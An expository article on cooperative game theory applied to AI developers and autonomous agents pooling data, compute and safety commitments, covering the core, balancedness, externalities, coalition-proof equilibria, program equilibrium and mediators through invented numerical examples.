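# Coalitional stability when AI agents and AI developers pool resources

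## The core and what it says about pooled AI resources

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players, called coalitions, could earn by working together and how their members might divide the earnings. A division is stable if no coalition could leave and do better on its own, and the core is the set of all stable divisions. Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 for traders in an economy, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. Its best-known applications are to markets and parliaments, but it applies whenever separate parties pool something valuable and remain free to withdraw.

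Two kinds of player in AI may pool resources. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), may pool training data, computing power, model capabilities or safety commitments, such as a joint promise to test every model before release. Autonomous agents, programs that use these models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, may pool skills, information and computing budgets. Here, a pool is any group of developers or agents that shares these resources under an agreement.

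The core's role for AI agents depends on who owns them. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, a monograph on the links between game theory and machine learning, treats the core as only a diagnostic when one party owns the whole team, because that party can keep the team together. When the agents have different owners, each owner can withdraw, and the core becomes the exact criterion for whether a rule for sharing the proceeds will hold. Developers are always in this second position unless they merge.

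### Worth, division and blocking

In an invented example, three AI labs, A, B and C, earn 4, 3 and 2 billion dollars a year working alone. A and B together earn 10, A and C earn 8, B and C earn 7, and all three earn 14. Each figure is the worth of a coalition S, written v(S), which is the total payoff its members can secure by working together. The coalition of all the players is called the grand coalition, N, so v(N) = 14. The game consists of the three players and these seven numbers, plus the simplifying assumption that money can move freely between the labs, so a coalition can split its worth in any way.

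A division splits the full worth of the grand coalition among the labs, so x(N) = v(N), where x(S) is the total that the members of S receive. Suppose a division gives 5 to A, 4 to B and 5 to C. A and B receive 9 between them, but they could earn 10 without C and split it 5.5 to 4.5. This makes them a blocking coalition, a group whose members could all do better by leaving and sharing what they can secure on their own. A coalition S blocks a division when v(S) > x(S).

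The core is the set of divisions x that no coalition can block, meaning that x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. The division (6, 5, 3) is in the core, as one can check line by line. The last column gives the Shapley value, a division explained below.

| Coalition | Worth | Receives under (6, 5, 3) | Receives under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5.83 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4.83 |
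| C | 2 | 3 | 3.33 |
| A and B | 10 | 11 | 10.67 |
| A and C | 8 | 9 | 9.17 |
| B and C | 7 | 8 | 8.17 |
| A, B and C | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Many other divisions are also stable. C can get at most 4, because A and B could make 10 without it, and by the same reasoning A can get at most 7 and B at most 6. Any split of the 14 is stable if it stays within these limits and gives each lab at least what it earns alone. The core therefore allows C to get 2 or 4, for example, and bargaining determines the actual split.

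### Complementary and overlapping resources

A game is superadditive if merging two coalitions S and T with no members in common never reduces their total value: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). The three-lab game is superadditive. For example, A and B earn a total of 7 apart and 10 together, and adding C to that pair raises the total for all three labs from 12 to 14.

Convexity is a stronger property. In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever T contains S and player i is in neither. Lab C earns 2 alone and adds 4 to A, to B or to both together. Lab A earns 4 alone and adds 7 to B, 6 to C and 7 to both. Lab B earns 3 alone and adds 6 to A, 5 to C and 6 to both. No lab's contribution falls as the coalition grows, so the game is convex, and a convex game always has a non-empty core. Intuitively,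 a player who joins later adds at least as much as it would have by joining earlier, so the full coalition always earns enough to pay everyone for staying.

Convexity also settles where the Shapley value lies. Lloyd Shapley proposed this division in 1953 as a way of paying players according to what they contribute. Let the labs join one at a time, pay each of them whatever it adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. In the order A, B, C, the payments are 4, 6 and 4; in the order C, B, A, they are 2 to C, 5 to B and 7 to A. Over all six orders A averages 35/6, B 29/6 and C 20/6, or 5.83, 4.83 and 3.33. For a game with n players the formula is

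φ(i) = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains player i, and s is the number of members of S.

Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that in a convex game the Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's corners. The corners of the three-lab core are (4, 6, 4), (7, 3, 4), (6, 6, 2) and (7, 5, 2), which are the payments that the arrival orders produce. Two orders produce each of the first two corners, so those corners count double in the average.

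AI resources may not be complementary in this way. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) models agents that form teams according to their skills. Because these skills overlap, an agent adds less to a team that already has most of what it offers, which is the reverse of convexity. The paper therefore does not claim the convex-game guarantee, and it leaves open whether a core exists outside the trivial case of agents with entirely separate skills. If money moves freely and every agent adds strictly less to a team than it produces alone, the full team produces less than its members would separately. No division of that output can keep them all in the team, and there is no reason to keep them together because they do better apart. Whether a core exists is harder to settle when skills overlap but pooling still brings gains.

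### An empty core, and the test for it

Suppose now that the three labs together earn only 12, perhaps because their datasets overlap or a three-way agreement is costly to run. Everything else stays the same. Adding C to A and B then raises their joint earnings by 2, which is what C earns alone.

No other partition (a division of all the players into separate coalitions) produces more than the full pool's 12. A and B together, with C working alone, also produce 12, the other two pairings produce 11 each, and three separate labs produce 9. The game is still superadditive, and somebody who cared only about the total would have no reason to break up the pool. Yet no division of the 12 is stable. Call the shares a, b and c. To keep every pair from leaving, the shares must satisfy a + b ≥ 10, a + c ≥ 8 and b + c ≥ 7. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 25, so the shares must total at least 12.5.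 Only 12 is available, so the core is empty.

The sum generalises into a test, which Serrano's (2007) survey *Cooperative Games* explains as time-sharing. If each lab spends half the year in each of the two pairs it could join, A and B earn 5 together, A and C earn 4, and B and C earn 3.5, for a total of 12.5. A pool of all three that earns less than 12.5 over the full year cannot satisfy all the pairs at once. The labs need not be able to run such a schedule in practice, because it is only a way of adding up their competing claims.

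A collection of coalitions is balanced if one can give each coalition a positive weight so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability*, describe such collections as a generalisation of partitions. In a partition, every coalition has weight 1. The three pairs that can be formed from three players are also balanced, with a weight of 1/2 each. The weights can be read as shares of the players' time. In a less obvious example with four players, player 1 spends a third of its time with each of the others, who spend their remaining two thirds as a trio.

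Olga Bondareva in 1963 and, independently, Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, proved that the core is non-empty exactly when no balanced collection earns more than the grand coalition, that is, when Σ w(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection with weights w(S). A game that meets this condition is called balanced. The addition just carried out proves one direction of the theorem. The other direction follows from duality in linear programming, by which the smallest total of shares that gives no coalition a reason to leave equals the largest total that any balanced schedule can earn. With three players, only the partitions and the schedule in which each pair works half the time need checking. Leaving out the grand coalition itself, these earn 9, 11, 11, 12 and 12.5, so the grand coalition must earn at least 12.5 for the core to be non-empty.

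The notions introduced so far thus come apart as the worth of the three-lab pool rises:

| Worth of all three labs together | Properties of the game |
|---|---|
| Below 12 | Not superadditive; another partition earns more |
| 12 to just under 12.5 | Superadditive, but the core is empty |
| Exactly 12.5 | One stable division: (5.5, 4.5, 2.5) |
| Above 12.5 and below 13 | Many stable divisions; the Shapley value is not among them |
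| 13 to just under 14 | The Shapley value is in the core, but the game is not convex |
| 14 or more | Convex |

Showing that a joint project creates value does not show that its members can agree on a stable split, because the total must also be large enough to give every subgroup, at the same time, at least what it could earn on its own. A contract that pays each lab its average contribution can also lead some labs to leave, even if the contract is fair. When the pool is worth 12.75, the Shapley value gives A and B about 9.83 between them, but they could earn 10 by leaving together. Other divisions of the same 12.75 would have kept them in.

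Balancedness matters for real resources such as data, which participants often swap instead of paying cash. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) models a group of organisations that each own a dataset and decide what fraction of it to share with each of the others. An organisation's payoff is the benefit of the data it receives minus the cost of what it gives. A stable exchange always exists if benefits show diminishing returns (each further batch of data helps less) and marginal costs rise (each further batch costs more to share). The reason is again time-sharing. The group can blend any balanced schedule of side deals into a single exchange, with each deal at the strength of its weight. Under diminishing returns, the blended data is worth at least the average of what the side deals offered, and under rising marginal costs,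 it costs no more than the average. The grand coalition can therefore always match its subgroups. The paper also shows that if either condition is dropped, there may be no stable exchange, even with as few as three participants.

Diminishing returns are plausible for data, and Song and colleagues point to evidence that neural network accuracy behaves this way. It is more doubtful that they hold for everything frontier developers might pool. If a training run is useless below some minimum amount of compute, the benefit of pooling jumps at that threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

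### Putting a price on departure

When the core is empty, the game may be close to having a safe division or far from it, and the least core measures how far. If any departing coalition loses a fixed amount ε, whatever its size, a division is safe when x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than the grand coalition. The least core is the set of divisions that are safe at the smallest ε for which a safe division exists.

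With the pool worth 12, the three pairs must receive at least 25 − 3ε in total to stay. Each member belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to 24, and the charge ε must be at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, only one division works: 5.33 for A, 4.33 for B and 2.33 for C. A and B together receive 9.67, the same as if they left, earned 10 and paid the charge. The other two pairs would also get the same whether they stayed or left. The charge could be an exit fee in a contract or the cost of rebuilding shared systems. Nobody pays it as long as the pool stays together, whereas raising the pool's worth to 12.5 would cost an outside sponsor 0.5 every year.

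For the original game, in which the pool is worth 14, the same calculation gives a charge of −1. So if the labs chose the division (6, 5, 3), the pool would hold even if any group could get a bonus of up to 1 for leaving.

The nucleolus extends this reasoning. A coalition's excess, v(S) − x(S), is the amount it could gain by leaving, and can be read as the size of its complaint. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It always exists, is unique, and lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty. In the three-lab game it is (6, 5, 3) at a worth of 14 and (5.33, 4.33, 2.33) at 12, because the least core is a single point in both cases. The later steps matter in an example from Garrido-Merchán, where three agents produce 10, 10 and 4 alone, the first two produce 26 together, either of them produces 16 with the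 third, and the full team produces 36. The least core fixes the third agent's share at 7 but allows any split of the remaining 29 that gives each of the first two at least 13; the nucleolus gives them 14.5 each. Garrido-Merchán regards the nucleolus as the natural fallback when no stable division exists.

### The majority game

The standard example of an empty core needs only three players. Suppose any two of three labs can impose a technical standard worth a total of 1 to the labs that impose it. A single lab earns 0, while any pair, or all three together, earns 1. If each of the three possible pairs worked together half the time, the pairs would earn 1.5 in total. This is more than the 1 that all three labs can earn together, so the game fails the balancedness test and its core is empty.

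To see the instability, suppose A and B agree to take 1/2 each. C, left with nothing, offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4, so both gain. A, now excluded, offers C an even split, which beats C's 0.4. B then has nothing and offers A 0.6. The excluded lab can always make another offer that benefits both itself and the lab that accepts, so no agreement lasts. The equal split of 1/3 each, which is both the Shapley value and the nucleolus, is also unstable, because any two labs could drop the third and take 1/2 each.

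Serrano finds the same cycle in a parliament of 100 seats, with one party of 35 and five of 13, where a bill needs 51 votes to pass. If the large party claims the whole surplus, the five small ones can unite and take 0.2 each. The large party can then win over two of them by offering 1/3 each and keep 1/3 for itself, and so on. Serrano interprets the empty core as describing how fragile any agreement is in such a game. Agreements are fragile because players can replace one another. A veto player, without whom no coalition can produce anything, would end the bidding.

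The least core requires a charge of 1/3 both in this majority game and for the three labs with a worth of 12. That is a third of everything at stake in the majority game, but under 3 per cent for the labs. An ordinary contract might well hold the labs together, but few partners would sign one with a fee of a third of the prize.

### What an empty core leaves open

An empty core means that every division has some blocking coalition, but it does not predict that a pool will collapse. Which coalition can block depends on the division. If the labs split their 12 as (6, 4, 2), only B and C have a reason to leave. Under (5.33, 4.33, 2.33), each of the three pairs could gain by leaving, and the game does not determine which pair would. Serrano notes that a game in this form leaves out the timing of moves and what each player knows at the time. A forecast of when a pool breaks up would need both.

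The loss from settling for less than the grand coalition may also be tiny. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) reports a superadditive game with an empty core, in which eight players pool their resources fully. The best possible arrangement is worth 5,609, and the best one that passes a weaker test of stability is worth 5,606, about 0.05 per cent less.

A non-empty core does not guarantee success either. Serrano describes Motty Perry and Philip Reny's bargaining procedure, in which players may make offers at any moment and any coalition that agrees may leave. Its stationary outcomes (those in which behaviour does not depend on past offers) coincide with the core when the game and all its subgames have non-empty cores. Real negotiations between companies have fixed agendas and private information, so they may not resemble this procedure.

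### Two assumptions behind the numbers

The analysis above assumes that a coalition's worth does not depend on what outsiders do. A and B earn 10 together whether C works alone, goes out of business or triples its spending. This assumption is implausible for competitors. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that train prediction models and compete for the same customers, so two firms that pool their data take customers from a third. Defining what a departing group can earn then requires specifying how the other firms respond. Tang and colleagues assume the response that hurts the departing group most, in which all the remaining firms share their data fully with one another. Under this assumption, a stable exchange always exists if customers flock to the most accurate firm, but it may not exist if they respond gradually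 to differences in accuracy. Game theorists handle such cases more generally with partition functions, which give a coalition a separate worth for each way the outsiders might group themselves.

The numbers also hold only if agreements are binding. The full coalition is worth 14 only if each lab delivers the data or compute it promised, and the labs receive (6, 5, 3) only if whoever collects the revenue pays it out. In non-cooperative game theory, by contrast, players can rely only on self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps out of its own interest. The seven worths don't determine whether lab C will still hand over its own data once it has A's.

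## When a pool's worth depends on what outsiders do

The earlier three-lab game left out externalities, the effects of a coalition's formation or actions on players outside it. A developer can lose customers to rivals that pool their data. It can also gain without doing anything, as when two other developers work out safety methods together and publish them.

*N-person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) introduced the partition function to capture such effects. The function gives each coalition S a worth V(S, π) that depends on the partition π to which S belongs. Three players can form five partitions: all together, all separate, or any of the three pairs with the remaining player alone. A single player therefore has two worths, one when the other two are together and one when they are apart, so the full table has ten entries instead of seven.

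Analyzing pools of AI resources requires the longer table, which lists a coalition's worth for each way outsiders might group themselves. Frontier developers sell to many of the same customers, compete for the same chips and share the damage to public trust when any of them has a serious accident. A joint purchase of compute can raise the price that outsiders pay, while a pact to test models before release lowers a risk that outsiders also face. Software agents also affect one another when they bid for the same tasks. But most research on how agents form coalitions gives each coalition a single worth, as Payne and Riley (2026) note in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*. Their own algorithm, which divides the work of calculating these worths among the agents, also leaves out externalities.

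*Coalition Formation*, a survey by Ray and Vohra (2013), explains how to derive the entries in the table. For each partition, every coalition is treated as a single player that fully coordinates its members and competes with the other coalitions. Its worth is what it earns in equilibrium, when no coalition can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The table thus contains a forecast of how coalitions act once they exist, but a group thinking of leaving also needs to predict which coalitions will exist afterwards, and the table doesn't show this. Ray and Vohra call this the prediction problem.

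### One set of payoffs, several expectations

Suppose that three labs are identical and that their worths, again invented and in billions of dollars a year, are as follows.

| Arrangement | Worth of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three pool | 16 | 16 |
| Two pool, one stays alone | 8 for the pair, 7 for the lone lab | 15 |
| All three stay alone | 3 each | 9 |

The full pool earns the most, but a lone lab's earnings rise from 3 to 7 when the other two pool.

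Under the delta assumption, the players left behind by a departing group stay together. A lab that leaves the full pool then expects 7, and two labs that leave together expect 8. To keep every lab, the pool would have to give each at least 7, or 21 in total, but it has only 16. The delta-core, the set of divisions that no group would leave under this assumption, is therefore empty.

The gamma assumption leaves the payoffs unchanged but has departing players expect those left behind to break up and work alone. A departing lab now expects only 3. Two departing labs still expect 8, since the one remaining lab would be alone anyway. An equal split gives each lab 5.33 and each pair 10.67, so nobody gains by leaving. The gamma-core contains every division of the 16 that gives each lab between 3 and 8.

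Both assumptions go back to Hart and Kurz's *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983). Chander and Tulkens's *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* (1997) developed the gamma-core for countries that pollute one another and could gain from a treaty. The gap between the two cores also appears beyond the invented numbers. Chan's *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) finds that a cartel of firms choosing how much to produce always has a non-empty gamma-core, but its delta-core is empty if there are three or more firms with nearly equal costs.

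The alpha assumption, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, is older and much more pessimistic. A departing group counts only on what it can guarantee itself if the outsiders do whatever hurts it most, even if it hurts them too. The table does not show this amount, because outsiders can harm the group through actions such as selling below cost, as well as through how they group themselves. If they could push any departing group's earnings down to zero, the alpha-core would contain every division of the 16 without a negative share, so even giving everything to A and nothing to B and C would count as stable.

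A departing group may also be unsure how the outsiders will arrange themselves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let the group assign a probability to each possible arrangement. If each of the three labs puts probability p on the other two staying together, it expects 7p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 4p, from leaving. The pool can give all three that much only if 3(3 + 4p) ≤ 16, so p can be at most 7/12, about 58 per cent. If the labs' beliefs differ, with A certain that the other two would stay together and B and C each giving this a probability of 3/8, the division (7, 4.5, 4.5) is stable, and A gets more because it expects more from leaving.

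Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that larger symmetric games in which outsiders' mergers benefit the leavers have a non-empty core if leavers expect more fragmentation as the number of outsiders grows. They justify this expectation by the difficulty of coordinating many players. But the expectation may be wrong, and if members stay only because they wrongly expect the pool to collapse after an exit, the pool is stable only until someone tries leaving.

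### Would the remaining labs really react that way?

After A leaves, B and C earn 8 together, or 4 each if they share equally. If they dissolved their pool, they would earn 3 each. Under gamma, then, A stays because it fears a reaction that would cost B and C 1 billion dollars a year each, and they seem to have little reason to go through with it. A contract could provide that the whole agreement lapses when any member withdraws, but B and C could sign a new one the next day. The clause would deter A only if B and C faced some obstacle to a new agreement, such as needing a competition authority's approval. Supposing that A supplied something essential to the pool would not explain the breakup either, because B and C would then earn less than 8 together.

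Retaliation of the alpha kind is even harder to believe. Suppose B and C could cut A's earnings from 7 to 2 by giving their models away, but doing so would cut their own from 8 to 5. Once A has left, they would lose 3 and gain nothing, unless the retaliation discouraged a later departure. Chan calls such threats "hardly credible" when a cartel makes them, and Ray and Vohra see no reason why a departing cartel should fear that its rivals will flood the market and drive profits to zero. Retaliation is more plausible when those retaliating would lose little. For example, a pool that controls scarce compute could give a former member's share to someone else.

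Delta fits the example best, since B and C do better together than apart. But it is only an assumption, and it can fail in games where one exit makes the next one attractive. Gamma and delta both fix the outsiders' reaction without regard to the outsiders' own interest, which is the objection Montero (2021) makes in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*.

### Following the chain of reactions

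Farsighted theories derive how others will react to a departure instead of assuming it. A group that is thinking of leaving predicts the sequence of moves that would follow and its final outcome, and it leaves only if it prefers that outcome to staying. Ray and Vohra use this reasoning in their theory of equilibrium binding agreements, in which coalitions can split but not merge again.

The calculation starts with every lab alone, which is stable because nothing is left to split. A pair beside a lone lab is also stable if the pair shares equally, because each member gets 4 and would get only 3 by leaving. However the full pool divides its 16, some lab receives at most 5.33. That lab can leave, correctly foreseeing that the other two will stay together, and earn 7. The full pool therefore splits into a pair and a lone lab, and the three labs' combined earnings fall by 1 billion dollars a year.

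This is the delta forecast, but it now depends on how much the pair earns, which plays no part in the delta assumption. If the pair earned 5 instead of 8, each member would have 2.5, and one of them would leave for 3. A lab in the full pool could see that its own exit would end with all three alone, and it would prefer to keep its 5.33. The farsighted forecast would then match the gamma assumption.

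Foresight can also hold a pool together when its core is empty. Ray and Vohra describe three politicians with power 4, 5 and 6, who share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. Any two of them have more power together than the third, so they could expel the third and immediately gain larger shares. But the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker and keep everything. The weaker member of each possible pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay in office.

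*A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) allows coalitions to merge again after a split, which reverses the conclusion about games like the three-lab example. Suppose the full pool splits its 16 equally and A leaves. B now has 4 instead of the 5.33 it had before, so it leaves the pair. All three labs are then alone with 3 each, and all gain by restoring the original pool. A ends where it began, so it had no reason to leave. Chander proves that an equal split is stable in this sense in any symmetric game where the full pool produces the most and members of smaller coalitions earn more per head. The example meets both conditions.

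B has some reason to walk out. It would lose 1 billion dollars a year while the labs are apart and gain 1.33 billion a year once the pool re-forms. The weak point is the return to the pool, which may not happen soon. Once all three labs are alone, each would rather wait for the other two to form a pair, which would give it 7 billion, than rejoin the pool for 5.33 billion. Chander's definition compares only final payoffs, so it leaves out the losses from a long separation, which would matter to labs that could fall a model generation behind in the meantime.

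Both theories keep the core, the test from the simpler theory. In Montero's bargaining model, the player who makes each offer is chosen at random, and coalitions cannot grow after they form. If the players form the grand coalition at once, their expected payoffs must lie in the core of a game in which each coalition's worth is what it would earn in equilibrium. Calculating that worth requires a forecast of how everyone else will react.

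### Wanting to stay out and wanting to get in

Externalities are positive when a merger between other coalitions raises a coalition's worth, and negative when the merger lowers it. The three-lab example has positive externalities, which tempt each lab to let the others do the pooling. The delta-core can be non-empty even with positive externalities. It is empty in this example because a lone lab earns 7 beside a pair, which is more than an equal share of the full pool. If a lone lab earned 5 instead, it would still benefit from the others' cooperation, but the full pool could give each lab 5, or 15 in total. The largest pact that members will keep without an enforcer also depends on how the payoff from staying out compares with a share of the pool.

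With negative externalities, players can lose by being left out of a pool. In an example of Montero's, three players earn 3 each on their own. Any two can merge and earn 7 together, 1 more than they earn separately, but their merger reduces the third player's earnings from 3 to 0. Bringing in the third then raises the total from 7 to 8. Each merger is profitable for those who make it, but the three players end up with 8 instead of the 9 they began with. If AI labs faced payoffs like these, they would form pools for defensive reasons and end up worse off as a group. The full pool would also be unstable, because however it divides its 8, some pair receives no more than 5.33 and could earn 7 by expelling the third member.

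The sign of the externality also determines which expectation makes leaving more attractive. Leavers do best if the others stay together when externalities are positive, which makes stability harder to achieve under delta, and if the others break up when externalities are negative, which makes it harder under gamma. Tang and colleagues assume the worst-case response for competing firms, which is therefore the delta assumption and the easier test in their model.

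In another example from Chander, which resembles a market with a front-runner, labs A and B earn 2 each and lab C earns 9 when all three are separate. Any two labs that pool earn 9 together, and the lab left out earns 1. All three together earn 15. If C expects A and B to remain separate after it leaves, it demands 9. A and B can also claim 9 between them, so the claims add up to 18, more than the 15 available, and the gamma-core is empty. If C expects A and B to pool, it can count on only 1 outside, and an equal split of 5 each is stable.

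The second expectation is more credible because A and B earn 9 together and only 4 apart. If a rule prevented A and B from pooling without C, C could be sure of getting 9 by staying out, and would join a pool of all three only for at least 9 of the 15. In this example, a restriction meant to prevent concentration among the smaller labs would increase the share that the largest lab could demand for cooperating.

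A real pool can have both positive and negative externalities. Two labs that share safety research and training data may reduce a third lab's risk and also take some of its customers. Suppose the reduction in risk is worth 6 to the third lab and the lost customers cost it 2. Its earnings then rise from 3 to 7, as in the first example, and it wants to stay out. If the lost customers cost it 8 instead, its earnings fall to 1 and it wants to join. The safety research is the same in both cases, so it is the commercial side of the pool that changes the third lab's decision.

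## Binding agreements and agreements that hold by themselves

The core assumes that agreements are binding, both among labs that stay in a pool and among labs that leave it together. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this assumption matters. Two labs, A and B, each choose whether to hand over a dataset or withhold it. The payoffs are the ones Tennenholtz uses in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, given here in billions of dollars with A's first.

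| | B hands over | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A withholds | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

With binding contracts, the labs can earn 8 together and each can secure 1 alone, so the core contains every split of the 8 that gives each lab at least 1. Without contracts, each lab does better by withholding, regardless of what the other does, so both withhold and end up with 1. Mutual withholding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

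### Deviations that would themselves hold

Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium, also from 1959, requires that no single player can gain by changing their choice, and that no group can change its choices together so that every member gains, while everyone else's choices stay the same. Mutual withholding fails this test because both labs would gain if they both handed over their data. Every other combination fails because a lab that hands over its data would gain by withholding it. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium.

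Yet the joint switch would not last, because each lab would then want to withhold again. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group can improve on it with a plan that would itself hold. The definition builds up from small groups to large ones. A profitable change by one player always counts against the agreement, because it needs nobody else's cooperation. A profitable change by two players counts only if neither would then gain by breaking away from it. A profitable change by three counts only if no single member or pair among them has a further change that counts.

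Mutual withholding is coalition-proof by this standard. Moreno and Wooders (1996) point out that if players can solve a game by repeatedly ruling out dominated choices, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, the game's unique equilibrium is also coalition-proof. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a simpler variant by Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz. It requires only that a group's new plan be a Nash equilibrium and ignores further moves by groups.

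An agreement among three players can hold because some of them cannot commit to a side deal. In an example adapted from *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games*, three labs earn 1 each under a common agreement. A and B could switch to a private deal that gives them 2 each and leaves C with nothing. But if only one of them switches, the other earns 3, and C and the lab that switched get nothing. The agreement isn't a strong equilibrium, because A and B would both gain from the private deal. It is coalition-proof, because each of them could then earn 3 instead of 2 by breaking that deal. If A and B could make the private deal binding, C could be left with nothing.

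### What developers can bind themselves with

Suppose the two labs in the prisoner's dilemma each place a deposit with a third party, which keeps the deposit of any lab that withholds its data. A lab that withholds while the other delivers now gets 6 minus the deposit, so any deposit above 2 makes handing over the data the better choice, whatever the other lab does. If an audit catches only half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed 4. If it catches one in ten, the deposit must exceed 20, which is more than twice what the labs can earn together, and no deposit deters a breach that an auditor can never establish.

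Much of what developers might pool is hard for a court to verify. It can confirm that a payment arrived or that a partner received a certain number of chip-hours, but it would struggle to establish that a lab withheld its best data, assigned its weaker researchers to the joint project or ran an unreported training project. A partner might know about the breach and still lack evidence that would convince a court.

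The same problem affects agreements about how AI systems will behave. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges considers developers who want their systems to bargain without damaging conflict. He argues that developers probably cannot agree directly on the rules their systems use to accept or reject offers, because these rules may be only implicit in what the systems have learned. They could more realistically agree on features of training, such as the rewards and the learning environment. Or they could build one joint system and divide the equity.

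Equity can influence conduct that no auditor sees. Suppose each lab owns a share s of the other's earnings but still makes its own decisions. If one lab delivers, the other gets 6(1 − s) by withholding and 4 by delivering, so withholding is the worse choice once s exceeds one third. Nobody has to prove what either lab did with its data, although both must report their earnings honestly. The drawback is that such large stakes bring the two companies close to a merger.

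Hardware can replace some promises. A joint cluster could require keys from all members before it runs a job, so that no member could divert the computing power on its own. Labs could also train on each other's data inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. These methods are better at protecting compute and data than at ensuring effort or good faith. To encourage those, labs that deal with each other repeatedly can threaten to stop cooperating, but the threat's effectiveness depends on how soon they notice a breach.

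### Programs that read one another

Software agents might be able to commit themselves in a way that companies cannot. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined it formally, using the example of two programmers who decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each submits a program that makes the choice, and a computer runs both programs.

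The method relies on a program being both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose A and B submit the same program, which hands over the data if the other program's text matches its own and withholds it otherwise. The texts match, so both labs hand over their data and each gets 4. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program withholds. B then gets at most 1, so it has no reason to switch. The labs cooperate even though they meet only once, and neither can exploit the other by moving second, because each program's response to the other is already written into it.

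Tennenholtz extends this to any number of players. Each program contains the agreed plan and, for every player, a punishment that the others will carry out if that player submits a different program. The punishment holds the deviator to its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat point is 1. Programs can therefore sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its threat point and that the players can produce through their own choices, which may be random.

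This includes some very unequal outcomes. Suppose the programs specify that A always hands over its data and B does so 30 per cent of the time. A then gets 1.2 on average and B gets 5.4. A would get at most 1 by submitting another program, so the arrangement holds. The labs can use readable code to enforce a deal, but they still have to bargain over which deal to enforce.

The proof also covers only deviations by one player at a time. In the majority game, where any two of three labs can take the whole prize, two labs could jointly submit new programs and split the prize, and the third lab's program could not stop them.

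### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator is a reliable party that offers to act for any player who delegates its choice. It announces in advance what it will do for each set of players who might accept, and it cannot force anyone to accept. In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare the offer to a conditional contract.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator promises to hand over both datasets if both labs delegate, and to withhold a lab's dataset if only that lab delegates. When both delegate, each gets 4. If one lab backs out, it gets 1 by withholding its dataset or 0 by handing it over, and the two labs cannot both get more than 4 by backing out together. Delegation by both labs is therefore a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator, although the original game has none. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz called this a strong mediated equilibrium.

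Their guarantees apply to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and swapping two players' choices just swaps their payoffs. If the core of such a game is non-empty, a mediator can achieve the largest possible total payoff without any group wanting to leave. If the core is empty, the mediator can still guard against departures by groups of up to k players when k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of players. With six identical labs, the guarantee covers groups of up to three, since 3! is 6, but with seven it covers only single labs. When k! does not divide the number of players, an equilibrium that guards against groups of up to k may or may not exist.

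The divisibility condition makes sense if one imagines dividing the players into equal groups. Six labs can form three pairs or two trios, and groups of the same size can secure the same amount. All six together can match the groups' total, so if they split it equally, no pair or trio gains by leaving. Three labs cannot divide into pairs, so the instability of the majority game can arise.

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, study a setting close to shared compute. In a version of one of their examples, ten agents each have one job to run. A fast cluster finishes jobs immediately unless all ten agents use it, in which case each job takes an hour. A slow cluster always takes 66 minutes. Every agent prefers the fast cluster whatever the others do, so all ten use it and wait a total of ten hours. A mediator can cut the total wait to 66 minutes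 by sending one agent, picked at random, to the slow cluster and the other nine to the fast one. If one agent refuses to let the mediator choose for it, the mediator sends all the others to the fast cluster, and the refusing agent waits at least an hour.

A mediator can always reach the best total in these games when jobs are of equal size, but the results are weaker when jobs are unequal. For two unequal jobs on two machines whose delays rise in proportion to their load, the best mediated outcome is at most about 21 per cent worse than the ideal. If delays can rise in any pattern, Davis and colleagues find that in the worst case a mediator does no better than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz report a more favourable result for players with unequal tasks who have the same options and receive the same payoff when they make the same choice. A mediator that observes all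 their choices can make the outcome that is best for the worst-off player a strong equilibrium, though this outcome may not have the highest total. Frontier developers, with their different stocks of data and compute, fit these conditions less well than agents running on one model with equal budgets.

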